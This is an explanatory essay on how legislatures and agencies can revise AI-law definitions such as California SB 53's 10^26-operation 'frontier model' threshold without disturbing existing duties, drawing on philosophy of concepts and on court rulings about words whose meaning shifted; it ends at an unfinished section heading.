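# Redefining technical terms in AI regulation without breaking existing commitments

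## What a definition does in an AI law

Laws on artificial intelligence attach duties to defined terms. A company owes a safety plan, an incident report or a test result only if its product falls under a term such as "frontier model" or "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". As the technology changes, legislatures, agencies and companies come under pressure to revise these terms. By then, other people have filed reports, opened inquiries, signed contracts and made promises based on the old wording. Revising a term without undoing these actions and commitments is mostly a drafting problem. Evidence is also a problem, because it is far from clear that anyone has yet redefined an AI term after duties under it had begun to apply.

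California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million trained its single large model with 3×10^26 operations, that model would have three times the threshold amount. If the legislature then raised the threshold to 10^27, the same model would have less than a third of the new amount and would no longer meet the definition.

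The difference matters because, as things stand, the developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Before releasing the model, or a substantially modified version, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the Attorney General of a specific and substantial danger. If it fails to publish, report or follow the framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million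 for each failure, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring.

If the threshold rises to 10^27 and the developer has nothing larger in training, it will no longer have any of these duties. Five of the statute's other definitions, including "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", contain the words "frontier model", so raising the threshold narrows them too. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, but they bind only a "frontier developer" as defined in the amended section. If the developer also had a larger model above the new threshold, it would remain a frontier developer, but the statute would only encourage it to report incidents involving the smaller model.

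### Why lawmakers count operations

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are examples. Researchers at Stanford coined the phrase in 2021 (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, *Defining Technologies of our Time*, 2026), and American drafters adopted it. The EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train such a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point.

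The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second and U the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average. A hundred thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of it, reach 3×10^26 in about 87 days. The other method starts from the model and works for many language models of the common "transformer" design:

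C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. A trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens again give 3×10^26.

Someone has to decide which compute counts toward a threshold. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so if a developer produces 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer has distilled into a smaller one. The Commission warns in its guidelines that these exclusions may change as technology evolves. A regulator could therefore move a model across a threshold by changing what counts,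 without changing the threshold itself. The Commission also tolerates an error of 30 per cent either way. That margin makes no difference to a model at 3×10^26, but it would leave the status of a model at 9×10^26 uncertain if the threshold were 10^27.

A legal definition can set a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a fixed value. The quantity measured is normally a proxy for the property that concerns the legislature. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and what it can do as a proxy for the risk it poses. It adds that definitions built on such layers of proxies are prone to drift away from their purpose.

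Lawmakers accept that weakness for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute when it budgets for training, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and count users only after release. This timing matters because a developer can't follow a rule about training data if it learns only after training that the rule applies. Compute is also fairly easy to measure with established methods, while experts still disagree about which tests of dangerous capability to trust.

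Compute is harder for outsiders to verify than its popularity suggests. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let each company decide whether it was in scope, which led to little visible compliance. Outsiders can sometimes rerun a capability test, but to confirm a compute figure they may need to monitor the developer's machines or the data centre that hosts them. A study in the EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify declared training runs, let alone undeclared ones. SB 53 nevertheless directs the state's technology department to weigh early knowledge, simplicity and outside verification when it proposes a new definition.

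The legal effect of a compute threshold varies between laws. In California, it alone decides whether a foundation model falls under the definition. In the EU, training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, which the provider may try to rebut. For the wider category of general-purpose models, the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP only as an indication, so a system that can only transcribe speech is excluded even if it was trained with ten times that amount. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter, and they want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Unlike raising the number, which changes what a term covers, replacing the metric may change what the term means.

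A fixed compute threshold covers too many models when computing becomes so cheap that ordinary models exceed it. It also misses highly capable models when better algorithms let developers build them with less compute than the threshold.

### Who can change the wording, and how fast

Normally, only the legislature that passed a statute can change a definition in it. SB 53 took almost nine months, from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature on 29 September, and it followed the veto of a broader bill the year before. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology. The department took public comments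 until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The National Law Review expects the law's scope to evolve because of this review. That may be right, but the legislature would have to act on a recommendation for it to change the law.

Legislatures can amend a law quickly when they choose to. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in June 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. A statute can also let another body change one of its provisions. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must do so when technological developments make it necessary.

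An agency can change a definition in its own rule, within the authority the statute gives it. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them, issues a final rule and then waits another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China.

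The US Supreme Court made this route less secure in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* explains that Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a particular term, so Adams and colleagues go too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. The agencies at risk are those that redefine a term with only implied permission.

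Guidance can change faster because it only records how an authority reads the law. The Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published the final text on 18 July. In those three months the compute figure for a general-purpose model rose tenfold, from 10^22 FLOP in the working paper to 10^23 in the final text (Orrick's *EU Commission*, 2025, compares the two). The Commission had noticed that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it thought did not represent the models the Act should cover. It can review the guidelines at any time and amend or withdraw them. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company would be unwise to treat the figure as optional advice.

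A voluntary pledge is the quickest to change, because the company that made it can usually rewrite it the same day. Many developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires large developers to have one and comply with it. Each developer still defines the capability thresholds in its own framework, so it controls key terms of the commitment that the law enforces. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

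### What a change can disturb

An existing commitment is a duty, promise or pending proceeding that arose under a term before someone redefined it. The developer with the 3×10^26 model could have five kinds of existing commitments on the day the definition changes.

Some duties are ongoing. The developer must review its framework every year and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If it has redacted part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. If the new definition takes effect in the second year, the amendment has to specify whether the developer must still keep that version for the remaining three.

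Others are past breaches. Suppose the developer discovered a critical safety incident in March, reported it 40 days later, and stopped meeting the definition in June. It broke the 15-day rule while the rule applied to it. A later amendment might preserve or cancel the penalty, but the text of a bill that only replaces one number with another doesn't specify which.

Pending proceedings raise the same doubt before anyone has established a breach. In October 2026, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to requests for safety information it had sent in late August, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The requests do not imply that any company has broken the law. But if a higher threshold released one of those companies during the inquiry, the Commission would need to know whether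 it could finish. When a provider contests the status of a single model and the Commission accepts its argument, EU practice is to end the extra duties when the Commission informs the provider. If the Commission refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A change to the threshold itself is different, and could release many models at once.

Contracts can also borrow a statutory term. A cloud company might require customers to disclose any "frontier model as defined in California law", or an insurer might exclude such models from a policy. If the legislature later amends the definition, the parties may disagree about whether they meant the version in force when they signed or the current one. Adams and colleagues found that drafters of legislation constantly reuse one another's definitions, often copying them whole, so a revision can also spread to other laws.

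Public pledges are the hardest commitments to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk. A company may also have told its customers that it tests every frontier model before release. If it took the term "frontier model" from California's statute, legislators there could change the definition so that the promise no longer covers any models, even though the wording on the company's website stays the same.

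## Changing what a term covers and changing what it means

A company that has promised to test every "frontier model" may later have to test more models than it expected. This could happen because developers have built new models that fit the old definition, or because a legislature has changed the definition. Philosophers separate the two cases by distinguishing a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the condition a thing must meet for the term to apply. Roughly, the extension is what a term covers and the intension is what it means.

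The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, explained why nobody can work out a term's meaning from a list of the things it covers. In his example, a linguist finds that Karl, a German speaker, applies the word *Pferd* to horses and to nothing else. The linguist could translate it as "horse" or as "horse or unicorn", and because there are no unicorns, both translations fit everything Karl has called a *Pferd*. To choose between them, the linguist has to ask about possible cases, for example by showing Karl a picture of a unicorn and asking whether he would use the word for it.

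Definitions of AI models leave the same gap. Here are five invented models, each with a score out of 100 on an imaginary test of dangerous capability:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^25 | 40 |
| B | 2×10^26 | 60 |
| C | 4×10^26 | 55 |
| D | 8×10^25 | 85 |
| E | 3×10^27 | 90 |

Among these five models, a rule for models trained with more than 10^27 operations covers only Model E, and so does a rule for models that score 88 or more. But if someone trained a sixth model with little compute and it scored 92, only the rule about scores would cover it. A legislature that checked its draft only against existing models would not see this difference.

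Carnap also noticed that people often have no settled meaning for cases they have never had to consider, which he called intensional vagueness. Karl can tell which living animals are human, but he would hesitate over a creature halfway between a man and a hawk. This hardly matters to Karl because he will never encounter such a creature, but AI developers do build such unusual cases. The European Commission, for instance, had to decide whether the compute used to train a very large model should count toward the training compute of a small model distilled from it.

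### Four ways a definition can change

A definition can be written as a rule R that sorts every model, actual or possible, into covered and not covered. For a threshold, the rule is:

R(m) = covered if q(m) > c, and not covered otherwise

Here q(m) is the measured quantity for model m, such as its training compute, and c is the number it has to exceed. If M(t) is the set of models that exist at time t, the extension at that time is:

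E(t) = {m in M(t) : R(m) = covered}

The extension is always written with its time, E(t), to distinguish it from Model E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the philosopher David Lewis credited Carnap with this treatment of an intension as a function that determines an extension.

The legislature also has a purpose, P, behind q and c. P is the property it cares about, and q is only a proxy for it. Because P does not appear in the formula, the legislature can replace it without changing the wording of the threshold.

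Suppose the rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The table shows the effect of changing one element while keeping the others the same.

| What changes | Rule afterwards | Models covered | Who enters | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases Model E | Compute above 10^26 | B, C, E | E | Nobody |
| The number | Compute above 10^27 | E | Nobody | B, C |
| The proxy | Score of 80 or more | D, E | D | B, C |
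| The purpose | Compute above 10^26 | B, C, E | Nobody | Nobody |

When a developer releases Model E, E(t) grows from {B, C} to {B, C, E} while R stays the same. An existing model can also enter E(t) without a change to R. California counts later fine-tuning towards the compute total, so if Model D's developer used another 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune it, the model would reach 1.1×10^26 and the rule would cover it. No existing model can leave, because training compute only accumulates. A model could leave if the definition compared models with one another, as some companies' definitions do. If "frontier" meant the three highest-scoring models, the release of Model E would push out Model C, even though neither the definition nor Model C had changed.

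Moving the threshold can only add or remove models in order of compute. From least to most compute, the models are A, D, B, C, E. If the legislature raises the threshold to 10^27, the rule stops covering B and C. If it lowers the threshold to 7×10^25, the rule also covers D. But no threshold can cover D without covering B, because B used more compute. Suppose the purpose is to catch dangerous models and a score of 80 marks a dangerous one. Then no threshold classifies all five models correctly. The original rule makes three mistakes, since it covers B and C and misses D. Raising the threshold to 10^27 leaves one mistake, missing D, and lowering it to 7×10^25 leaves two, covering B and C.

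Replacing compute with a cut-off score of 80 classifies the models correctly, but only because the example assumes that the score measures danger perfectly. Real tests of dangerous capability are proxies too. The choice of cut-off also matters as much as the change of proxy. With a cut-off of 50, the rule would cover B, C, D and E, adding D without removing any model already covered. A legislature that wants to keep every existing duty in force can therefore change the proxy and set the cut-off low enough to include the lowest-scoring model already covered.

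Suppose the legislature stops worrying about catastrophes and decides to track how much electricity AI training consumes. Compute is a reasonable proxy for electricity use too, so it leaves the threshold at 10^26, and the same three models remain covered. But the reasons for changing the threshold are now different. If chips become more efficient, the legislature has a reason to raise the number, because the same amount of training uses less power. Model D, which scores 85, matters less than Model C, which scores 55 but used five times the compute. A duty to assess catastrophic risk no longer serves the law's purpose in covering these models.

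### Is a new number a new meaning?

Strictly speaking, a legislature that raises a threshold changes what the term means as well as what it covers. Carnap's question about possible cases brings out the difference. A model trained with 5×10^26 operations, whether or not anyone has built it, falls under the old rule but not under a rule set at 10^27, so the two rules have different intensions. Only the coverage changes when new models appear under an unchanged rule. The same can be said of an amended threshold only if the number serves a lasting concept that the law states elsewhere. In that case, the legislature has kept the concept and corrected its estimate of where the concept begins to apply.

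California's statute offers little support for that reading, because its definition of "frontier model" adds only a number to "foundation model". "Catastrophic risk" can't be the lasting concept either, since the statute defines that term by reference to frontier models. The EU, by contrast, uses its number to presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", a phrase that would stay in the law if the number changed.

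There is a much older dispute, which began in science and philosophy rather than law, about whether a new rule can be a better version of an old term or only a different term with the same name. In *Meaning and Necessity*, Carnap describes explication as replacing a familiar but vague concept with a new, exact one. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2016) sets out the procedure. The theorist first identifies which use of the old term is meant (for example, "fish" the animal, not the sign of the zodiac), then lays down explicit rules for the new concept. In one of Carnap's examples, biologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with *piscis*, which in simplified form means a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. The new concept excludes whales, which the everyday one had included.

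Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria. The new concept has to be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters. It should be more exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can state many general laws with it. If two candidates do about equally well on these criteria, the simpler one is preferable.

A threshold of 10^26 is a fair explication of "one of the most capable models" by the standards of exactness and simplicity, but it does badly on similarity. Model D is the second most capable of the five, so excluding it is like excluding whales from the fish, but without a biologist's reason for doing so. Fruitfulness doesn't carry over directly, since no scientist needs laws of nature about models above 10^26. A closer legal equivalent is whether the statute's duties make sense for everything it covers. This difference is one reason to be careful with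 the analogy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes law among the fields where explication occurs, but Brun reserves the word for theoretical work and treats changes made for other purposes as a related activity with its own standards.

Brun also argues that similarity depends on the purpose of the new concept, not on how far the two extensions overlap. Botanists' "berry" excludes strawberries and includes bananas, which suits botany but not recipes. Before Model E existed, replacing the threshold of 10^26 operations with a score of 80 would have moved coverage from B and C to D alone, so no model would have stayed under the term. By Brun's standard this could still be an adequate replacement if D was the kind of model the legislature had been trying to catch, though the developers of B and C would find it harder to see the result as the same law.

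### Strawson's objection

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing everyday concepts with scientific ones fails to answer the questions people had asked with the everyday ones. To do so, he wrote, is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs the argument with the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to be mistaken, yet the plate can't be both warm and cold. If we talk about temperature instead, we can settle the matter with a thermometer, whatever either of them feels. But we still don't know why the original reasoning about warmth seemed sound, and we have stopped using the concept that gave rise to the puzzle.

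Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Pinder sides with the philosopher Patrick Maher, who responds that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, and that someone who wants to understand the pocketknife learns nothing from its replacement.

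Law involves both kinds of people. A legislator, like the bacteriologist, loses nothing by abandoning an old definition if a new one better identifies whose models need safety plans. But if a customer who relied on a company's promise asks whether it tested Model C, as it promised in January, the company can't answer by saying that Model C stopped being a frontier model in June. Strawson's objection is therefore weak against amending a definition, but strong against using the amended definition to answer a question that arose under the old one.

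Herman Cappelen, a philosopher who works on revising concepts, has since generalized the objection. As McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe it, the worry applies to every proposal to give an existing word a new intension or extension. Even if such a proposal succeeds, people will have changed the topic rather than found a better way to talk about the old one.

The most rigid version assumes that a concept's content is essential to it, so any change of content produces a new concept. On that view, a threshold of 1.1×10^26 defines a different concept from a threshold of 10^26. This may be logically tidy, but it puts a small correction and a complete change of purpose in the same category. *What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) argues that every revision may well replace a concept, but that whether the topic survives depends on whether people have replaced a conceptual tool or a conceptual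 role. In the five-model example, the number and the proxy are tools, and the purpose determines their role.

### Keeping the same purpose

Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, argues that a concept can change its content and remain the same concept. Her example is the metre, which scientists have redefined at least six times since 1798. Some redefinitions changed the concept's content by altering the length very slightly. We can still reasonably call it one concept, because each change gave people a more stable, precise or useful version of what they already wanted.

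Haslanger admits that the metre is an easy case, because people stipulated its length and agreed about what they were trying to achieve. Most of the concepts she cares about, such as race and family, did not start that way. "Frontier model" is closer to the metre in this respect, because a legislature adopts a statutory definition on a known date, in published words, usually after a recorded debate about its aims. The two cases differ in the size of the change. If a merchant agreed to deliver 100 metres of cloth just before a tiny adjustment to the metre, neither party would notice the difference. The developers of B and C will certainly notice when a threshold moves from 10^26 to 10^27.

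For harder cases, Haslanger looks to a concept's function. If people can't use a concept for what they need because of its current content, they have good reason to change that content. The philosopher Amie Thomasson, whose work Haslanger draws on, suggests asking what a concept enables people to do that they couldn't do, or couldn't do as well, without it. This question applies even if nobody designed the concept. Kazankov, in a dissertation on assessing concepts, similarly takes a concept's function to be the effects that lead a group to keep using an expression.

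Cappelen doubts that this helps. He thinks the only uncontroversial function of the word "salmon" is to talk about salmon, which doesn't settle how far its meaning may shift. This objection is weaker for legal terms because duties depend on them. Anyone can infer from the duties in California's statute that "frontier model" is meant to pick out models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Replacing compute with a good capability score would serve that function better, while replacing it with electricity use would not.

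The argument from function has two weaknesses when the term is legal. The first is that laws usually serve several purposes, and a compute threshold also spares small developers the cost of compliance. If Model D belongs to a company with 12 employees, the safety purpose favours covering it and the other purpose favours leaving it out. Knowing the term's function doesn't resolve the conflict, because the term serves both purposes. The second weakness concerns notice. Model D's developer checked the statute, found that 8×10^25 was below the threshold and published no safety report. D may always have been the kind of model that worried the legislature, and that can be a reason to change R. But the term's function can't take the place of R, so the developer has broken no rule.

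Haslanger's chapter in Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020) distinguishes the function of a concept from a functional concept, which classifies things by what they do. "Heart" is a functional concept because a heart counts as one by pumping blood. "Safety component" in the EU AI Act is largely functional too, since a part can qualify by performing a safety function. California's "frontier model" has a function in the law, but it is not a functional concept because it is defined by compute. This difference affects how often a definition needs amending. The EU's existing words can cover a new kind of safety component as soon as engineers invent it, whereas California has to change its text if engineers find a way to build dangerous models with less compute.

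### Keeping the same topic

Cappelen answers the objection by arguing that topics are coarser than extensions, so two people can talk about the same topic even if their words cover slightly different things. Huetter Almerigi (2024) explains in *Do you value topic continuity* that the aim is to be able to say, after a revision, that we are still talking about the thing we set out to talk about better. Suppose one senator says in 2025 that frontier models need oversight, and another says so in 2030, after the threshold for counting as a frontier model has risen tenfold. A journalist can fairly report that they agree.

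Sharing a topic is enough for a debate, a hearing or a comparison between countries, but enforcement needs something more exact. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, argues that some revisions call for a particularly strong kind of continuity. Revising a definition that decides who pays a penalty is a good candidate. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* adds that accounts like Cappelen's make it easier to overlook merely verbal disputes. For example, a company might insist that it tested every frontier model while a regulator insists that it missed Model B. If the company is using a threshold of 10^27 and the regulator 10^26, they may agree on every fact about the testing. Telling them that they share a topic would only delay their discovering that they use different definitions.

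Cappelen is also pessimistic about deliberate change, because he thinks the processes that give words their meanings are largely inscrutable and beyond anyone's control. This may be right about "marriage" or "freedom", but a legislature can change the statutory meaning of "frontier model" on a date it chooses. It can't control how journalists, engineers and marketing departments use the phrase elsewhere, including in the contracts some of them will write.

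### Concept and conception

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a distinction that suits statutes better. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean to limit the instruction to them. The children might later persuade him that something he had thought fair was unfair, and he would say that his instruction had covered it all along. He gave them the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it. Had he laid down his conception instead, his own view of fairness would have been decisive. Dworkin read broad constitutional phrases, such as the American ban on cruel and unusual punishments, as appeals to concepts. (Haslanger also writes of "conceptions", but she means the different grasp that a vet and a dog owner have of the same concept, dog.)

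A ban on "deceptive techniques" fits this pattern because legislators can prohibit deception and leave others to work out what counts as deception by a chatbot. A later, better account of deception would be a new conception of the same concept. A bare threshold, such as 10^26 operations, does not fit because it is not a conception of anything until the text explains what it is supposed to indicate.

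The distinction also doesn't settle who may replace one conception with another. Dworkin was thinking mainly of judges, but a technical threshold is more naturally changed by an agency with power to amend it, and many courts hold a statute's words to the meaning they had at enactment. The concept must also be specific enough to rule something out, or it can't keep a term's meaning stable. If a law covered "models that warrant public attention", a threshold based on catastrophic risk and one based on electricity use could both pass as conceptions of it.

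A two-layer definition puts Dworkin's distinction into the text of a law. It states a lasting concept and, beneath it, a replaceable test for applying the concept. A drafter might write:

> A frontier model is a foundation model whose capabilities could materially help someone cause mass casualties. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is presumed to be a frontier model unless its developer shows otherwise. The agency may designate other models that meet the description, and may replace the 10^26 threshold with a test that identifies frontier models more accurately.

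Under this definition, the law initially presumes that B, C and E are frontier models. The developers of B and C can try to rebut the presumption with their scores of 60 and 55. The agency can designate Model D, with its score of 85, despite its low compute. If the agency later raises the compute threshold to 10^27, it changes only the test, so it can truthfully say that "frontier model" still means the same thing.

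The word "presumed" allows exceptions to the number. If the drafter had written that every model above the number *is* a frontier model and no other model is, B and C could not be excluded and D could not be included. The concept would then guide future revisions without affecting any present case. Some legislatures may prefer that, because applying the concept to individual models brings back the vagueness that the number was meant to remove. The agency may meet models for which its own concept gives no clear answer, like Karl faced with the creature that is half man and half hawk.

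### Telling revision from replacement

Haslanger deliberately offers no algorithm for deciding when and how to change a concept's content. She regards it as a matter of judgement. Four questions can at least make the judgement easier to check:

1. What lasting concept did the law state before the change? The answer has to come from the old law, not from the explanation that accompanies the new one.
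2. Does the new rule sort existing models better, by the standard of that concept?
3. Would it also sort better among models that nobody has built yet but someone plausibly could?
4. Do the duties attached to the term still make sense for everything the new rule covers?

If the old law stated a concept and the answer to the other questions is yes, the change is a revision. If the old law contained only a number, a new number replaces the meaning, even if the change is small and sensible. A change of purpose also replaces the meaning, even if the term still covers the same models.

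If a score of 80 again marks a dangerous model under the two-layer definition above, replacing compute with the score passes on every count. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 passes for the five existing models, where it reduces the mistakes from three to one, but it may fail for future models. If better algorithms make models like D common over the next few years, the higher threshold will miss more and more of them, leaving the test worse than it was before the revision.

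The answer can be harder to find when the legislature's motive is unclear. A legislature might raise the number because models like B and C have turned out to be harmless or because their developers complained about the cost, and the text of the amendment would be the same either way. The scores provide some evidence, since a safety rationale fits exempting models that score 60 and 55 but not one that scores 85. Often, though, the original number was a compromise between legislators who wanted different things. Then there may be no single concept to find, and it is more honest to treat the change as a replacement.

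Small changes can also add up to a large one. An agency could raise a threshold tenfold three times, each time reasonably arguing that the new number was close enough to the last, and end up with a threshold a thousand times the original. The agency therefore needs to compare each new test with the concept in the statute as well as with the previous test.

Broadening a concept changes what the term means, but it disrupts existing duties less than narrowing the concept does. Suppose the legislature replaces "mass casualties" with "death or serious injury". Every model that met the old description also meets the new one, so existing duties keep their basis and the legislature adds to them. The reverse change would remove the basis for some duties that people have already begun to perform.

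Even if a new threshold is a better test of the same concept, it can leave open whether a developer owes a penalty for a report it filed late under the old one. Pinder's distinction between partial and full explication in science is useful here. A physicist who introduces the concept of temperature but keeps using "warmer" in the same theory has only partially explicated "warmer". The explication becomes full when the old concept is no longer used in the theory. A legislature can similarly apply the new threshold to future conduct and keep the old one for duties that have already arisen, or it can remove the old threshold altogether.

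## What courts do when a definition moves

No court appears to have ruled on an AI term that lawmakers redefined after duties under it had begun. Judges have faced the same problem with money, newspapers, electric motors and marijuana, and their answers depend largely on who changed the definition, if anyone did. If the text has not changed, the parties dispute whether it covers something new. If an agency has filled in the definition, the dispute is about the agency's power to do so. If the legislature has amended the definition, courts have to decide what happens to earlier duties and breaches.

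### Fixed meaning, new applications

In 1937 the US Congress taxed railroads and their employees on "compensation", which it defined as "any form of money remuneration". Decades later some railroads were paying employees partly in stock options, and the government argued that the tax covered those too. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the railroads. It reasoned that people in 1937 ordinarily understood "money" as a medium of exchange, and that people rarely buy things with stock. The same Congress had also taxed "all remuneration" in a companion law for other workers, so it seemed to have chosen the narrower phrase on purpose.

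Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that nobody can hand a paycheck to a grocery cashier either. About half of the employees in the case had ticked a box to have their options converted to cash and deposited in their bank accounts. He added that people's idea of money changes over time; it once included cowrie shells and may one day include Bitcoin. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment but that "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world". He reasoned that electronic pay transfers, though perhaps rare in 1937, count as money because they are a medium of exchange, while stock was not one then and is not one now.

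In *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same approach to the case of Dominic Oliveira, a truck driver who accused his company of paying him less than the minimum wage. His contract called him an independent contractor and sent all disputes to arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 exempts transport workers' "contracts of employment", a phrase that many lawyers today would limit to employees. In 1925 it usually meant any agreement to perform work, so all eight participating justices let Oliveira stay in court. Justice Gorsuch wrote that judges who give old words new meanings risk amending statutes without Congress and may disrupt the plans of people who relied on the settled meaning.

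Reading a term by its original meaning doesn't always favour whoever wants to escape a duty. In Oliveira's case, the old meaning was wider than the modern one. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court used the same approach to hold that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender workers, a result few people expected in 1964.

California's courts have their own rules of interpretation, so these rulings would be persuasive but not binding in a dispute about SB 53. If a judge there followed them, a model with an architecture nobody had thought of in 2025 could still be a "foundation model". The unit of measurement might cause more trouble, because SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" and some experimental analogue chips multiply numbers by passing currents through a circuit. A regulator would argue that these chips do the same thing in a new way, like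 electronic pay, while the developer would argue that they do something different, like stock options. Neither could persuade a court following *Wisconsin Central* that 10^26 had come to mean 10^27 because computing had become cheaper.

### Statutes that are "always speaking"

British courts start from a different presumption, that a statute is "always speaking", so they normally interpret it in light of later changes, including technology that Parliament could not have foreseen. In *Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords considered a 1990 law that defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists had since found a way to create embryos without fertilisation. The judges held that the law covered these too, because they read the words about fertilisation as specifying when an embryo begins to count under the law, not how it must be created.

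The UK Supreme Court considered a limit on that approach in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* (2023). Britain charged no value added tax on newspapers, and the publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun* claimed back more than £35 million in tax on digital editions sold between 2010 and 2016. A tribunal had found that readers regarded the digital and printed editions as fundamentally the same, but all five Supreme Court judges rejected the claim.

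EU law, which still governed the tax, required a strict reading of exemptions and did not let Britain extend this one beyond its scope at the end of 1975. At that date a newspaper was a printed object that could be read without a separate device. The lead judgment treated a digital edition as a service, different in kind from printed goods. The publisher argued that digital editions served the exemption's purpose of promoting literacy and informed debate just as well. But a rolling online news service would also serve that purpose, and nobody calls that a newspaper.

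The judges also noted that Parliament had expressly extended the exemption to electronic editions in 2020, which would have been unnecessary if the old word already covered them. Similarly, if a legislature amends an AI definition merely to make it clearer, a developer accused of an earlier breach can cite the amendment as evidence that the old wording did not cover its model.

Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought the "always speaking" rule too general to be useful. In the full judgment, published by the National Archives, he argued that courts should not update a word because its ordinary sense has shifted. For example, a statute of 1487 required a jury of "twelve sad men", when "sad" meant sober, and the word's later change in meaning should not have changed who could serve. Words such as "safe" and "reasonable" are different because Parliament can expect standards to change,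 so courts should generally apply current standards. He did not consider new technology a reason either to extend a statute or to confine it.

Lord Leggatt's best illustration is a pair of cases about bicycles. In 1879 judges held that a cyclist was driving a "carriage" under a law against furious driving, because the law protected pedestrians. A year later other judges held that a bicycle was not a "carriage" under a law that charged tolls. A British court might similarly read "foundation model" broadly in a duty to report lethal accidents and narrowly in a tax on developers. Lord Leggatt's doubts have not displaced the general rule. The Court of Appeal relied on the lead judgment's version of that rule in October 2024, in a case about spyware that Bahrain had allegedly planted on dissidents' computers in Britain.

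### A generic word in a permanent treaty

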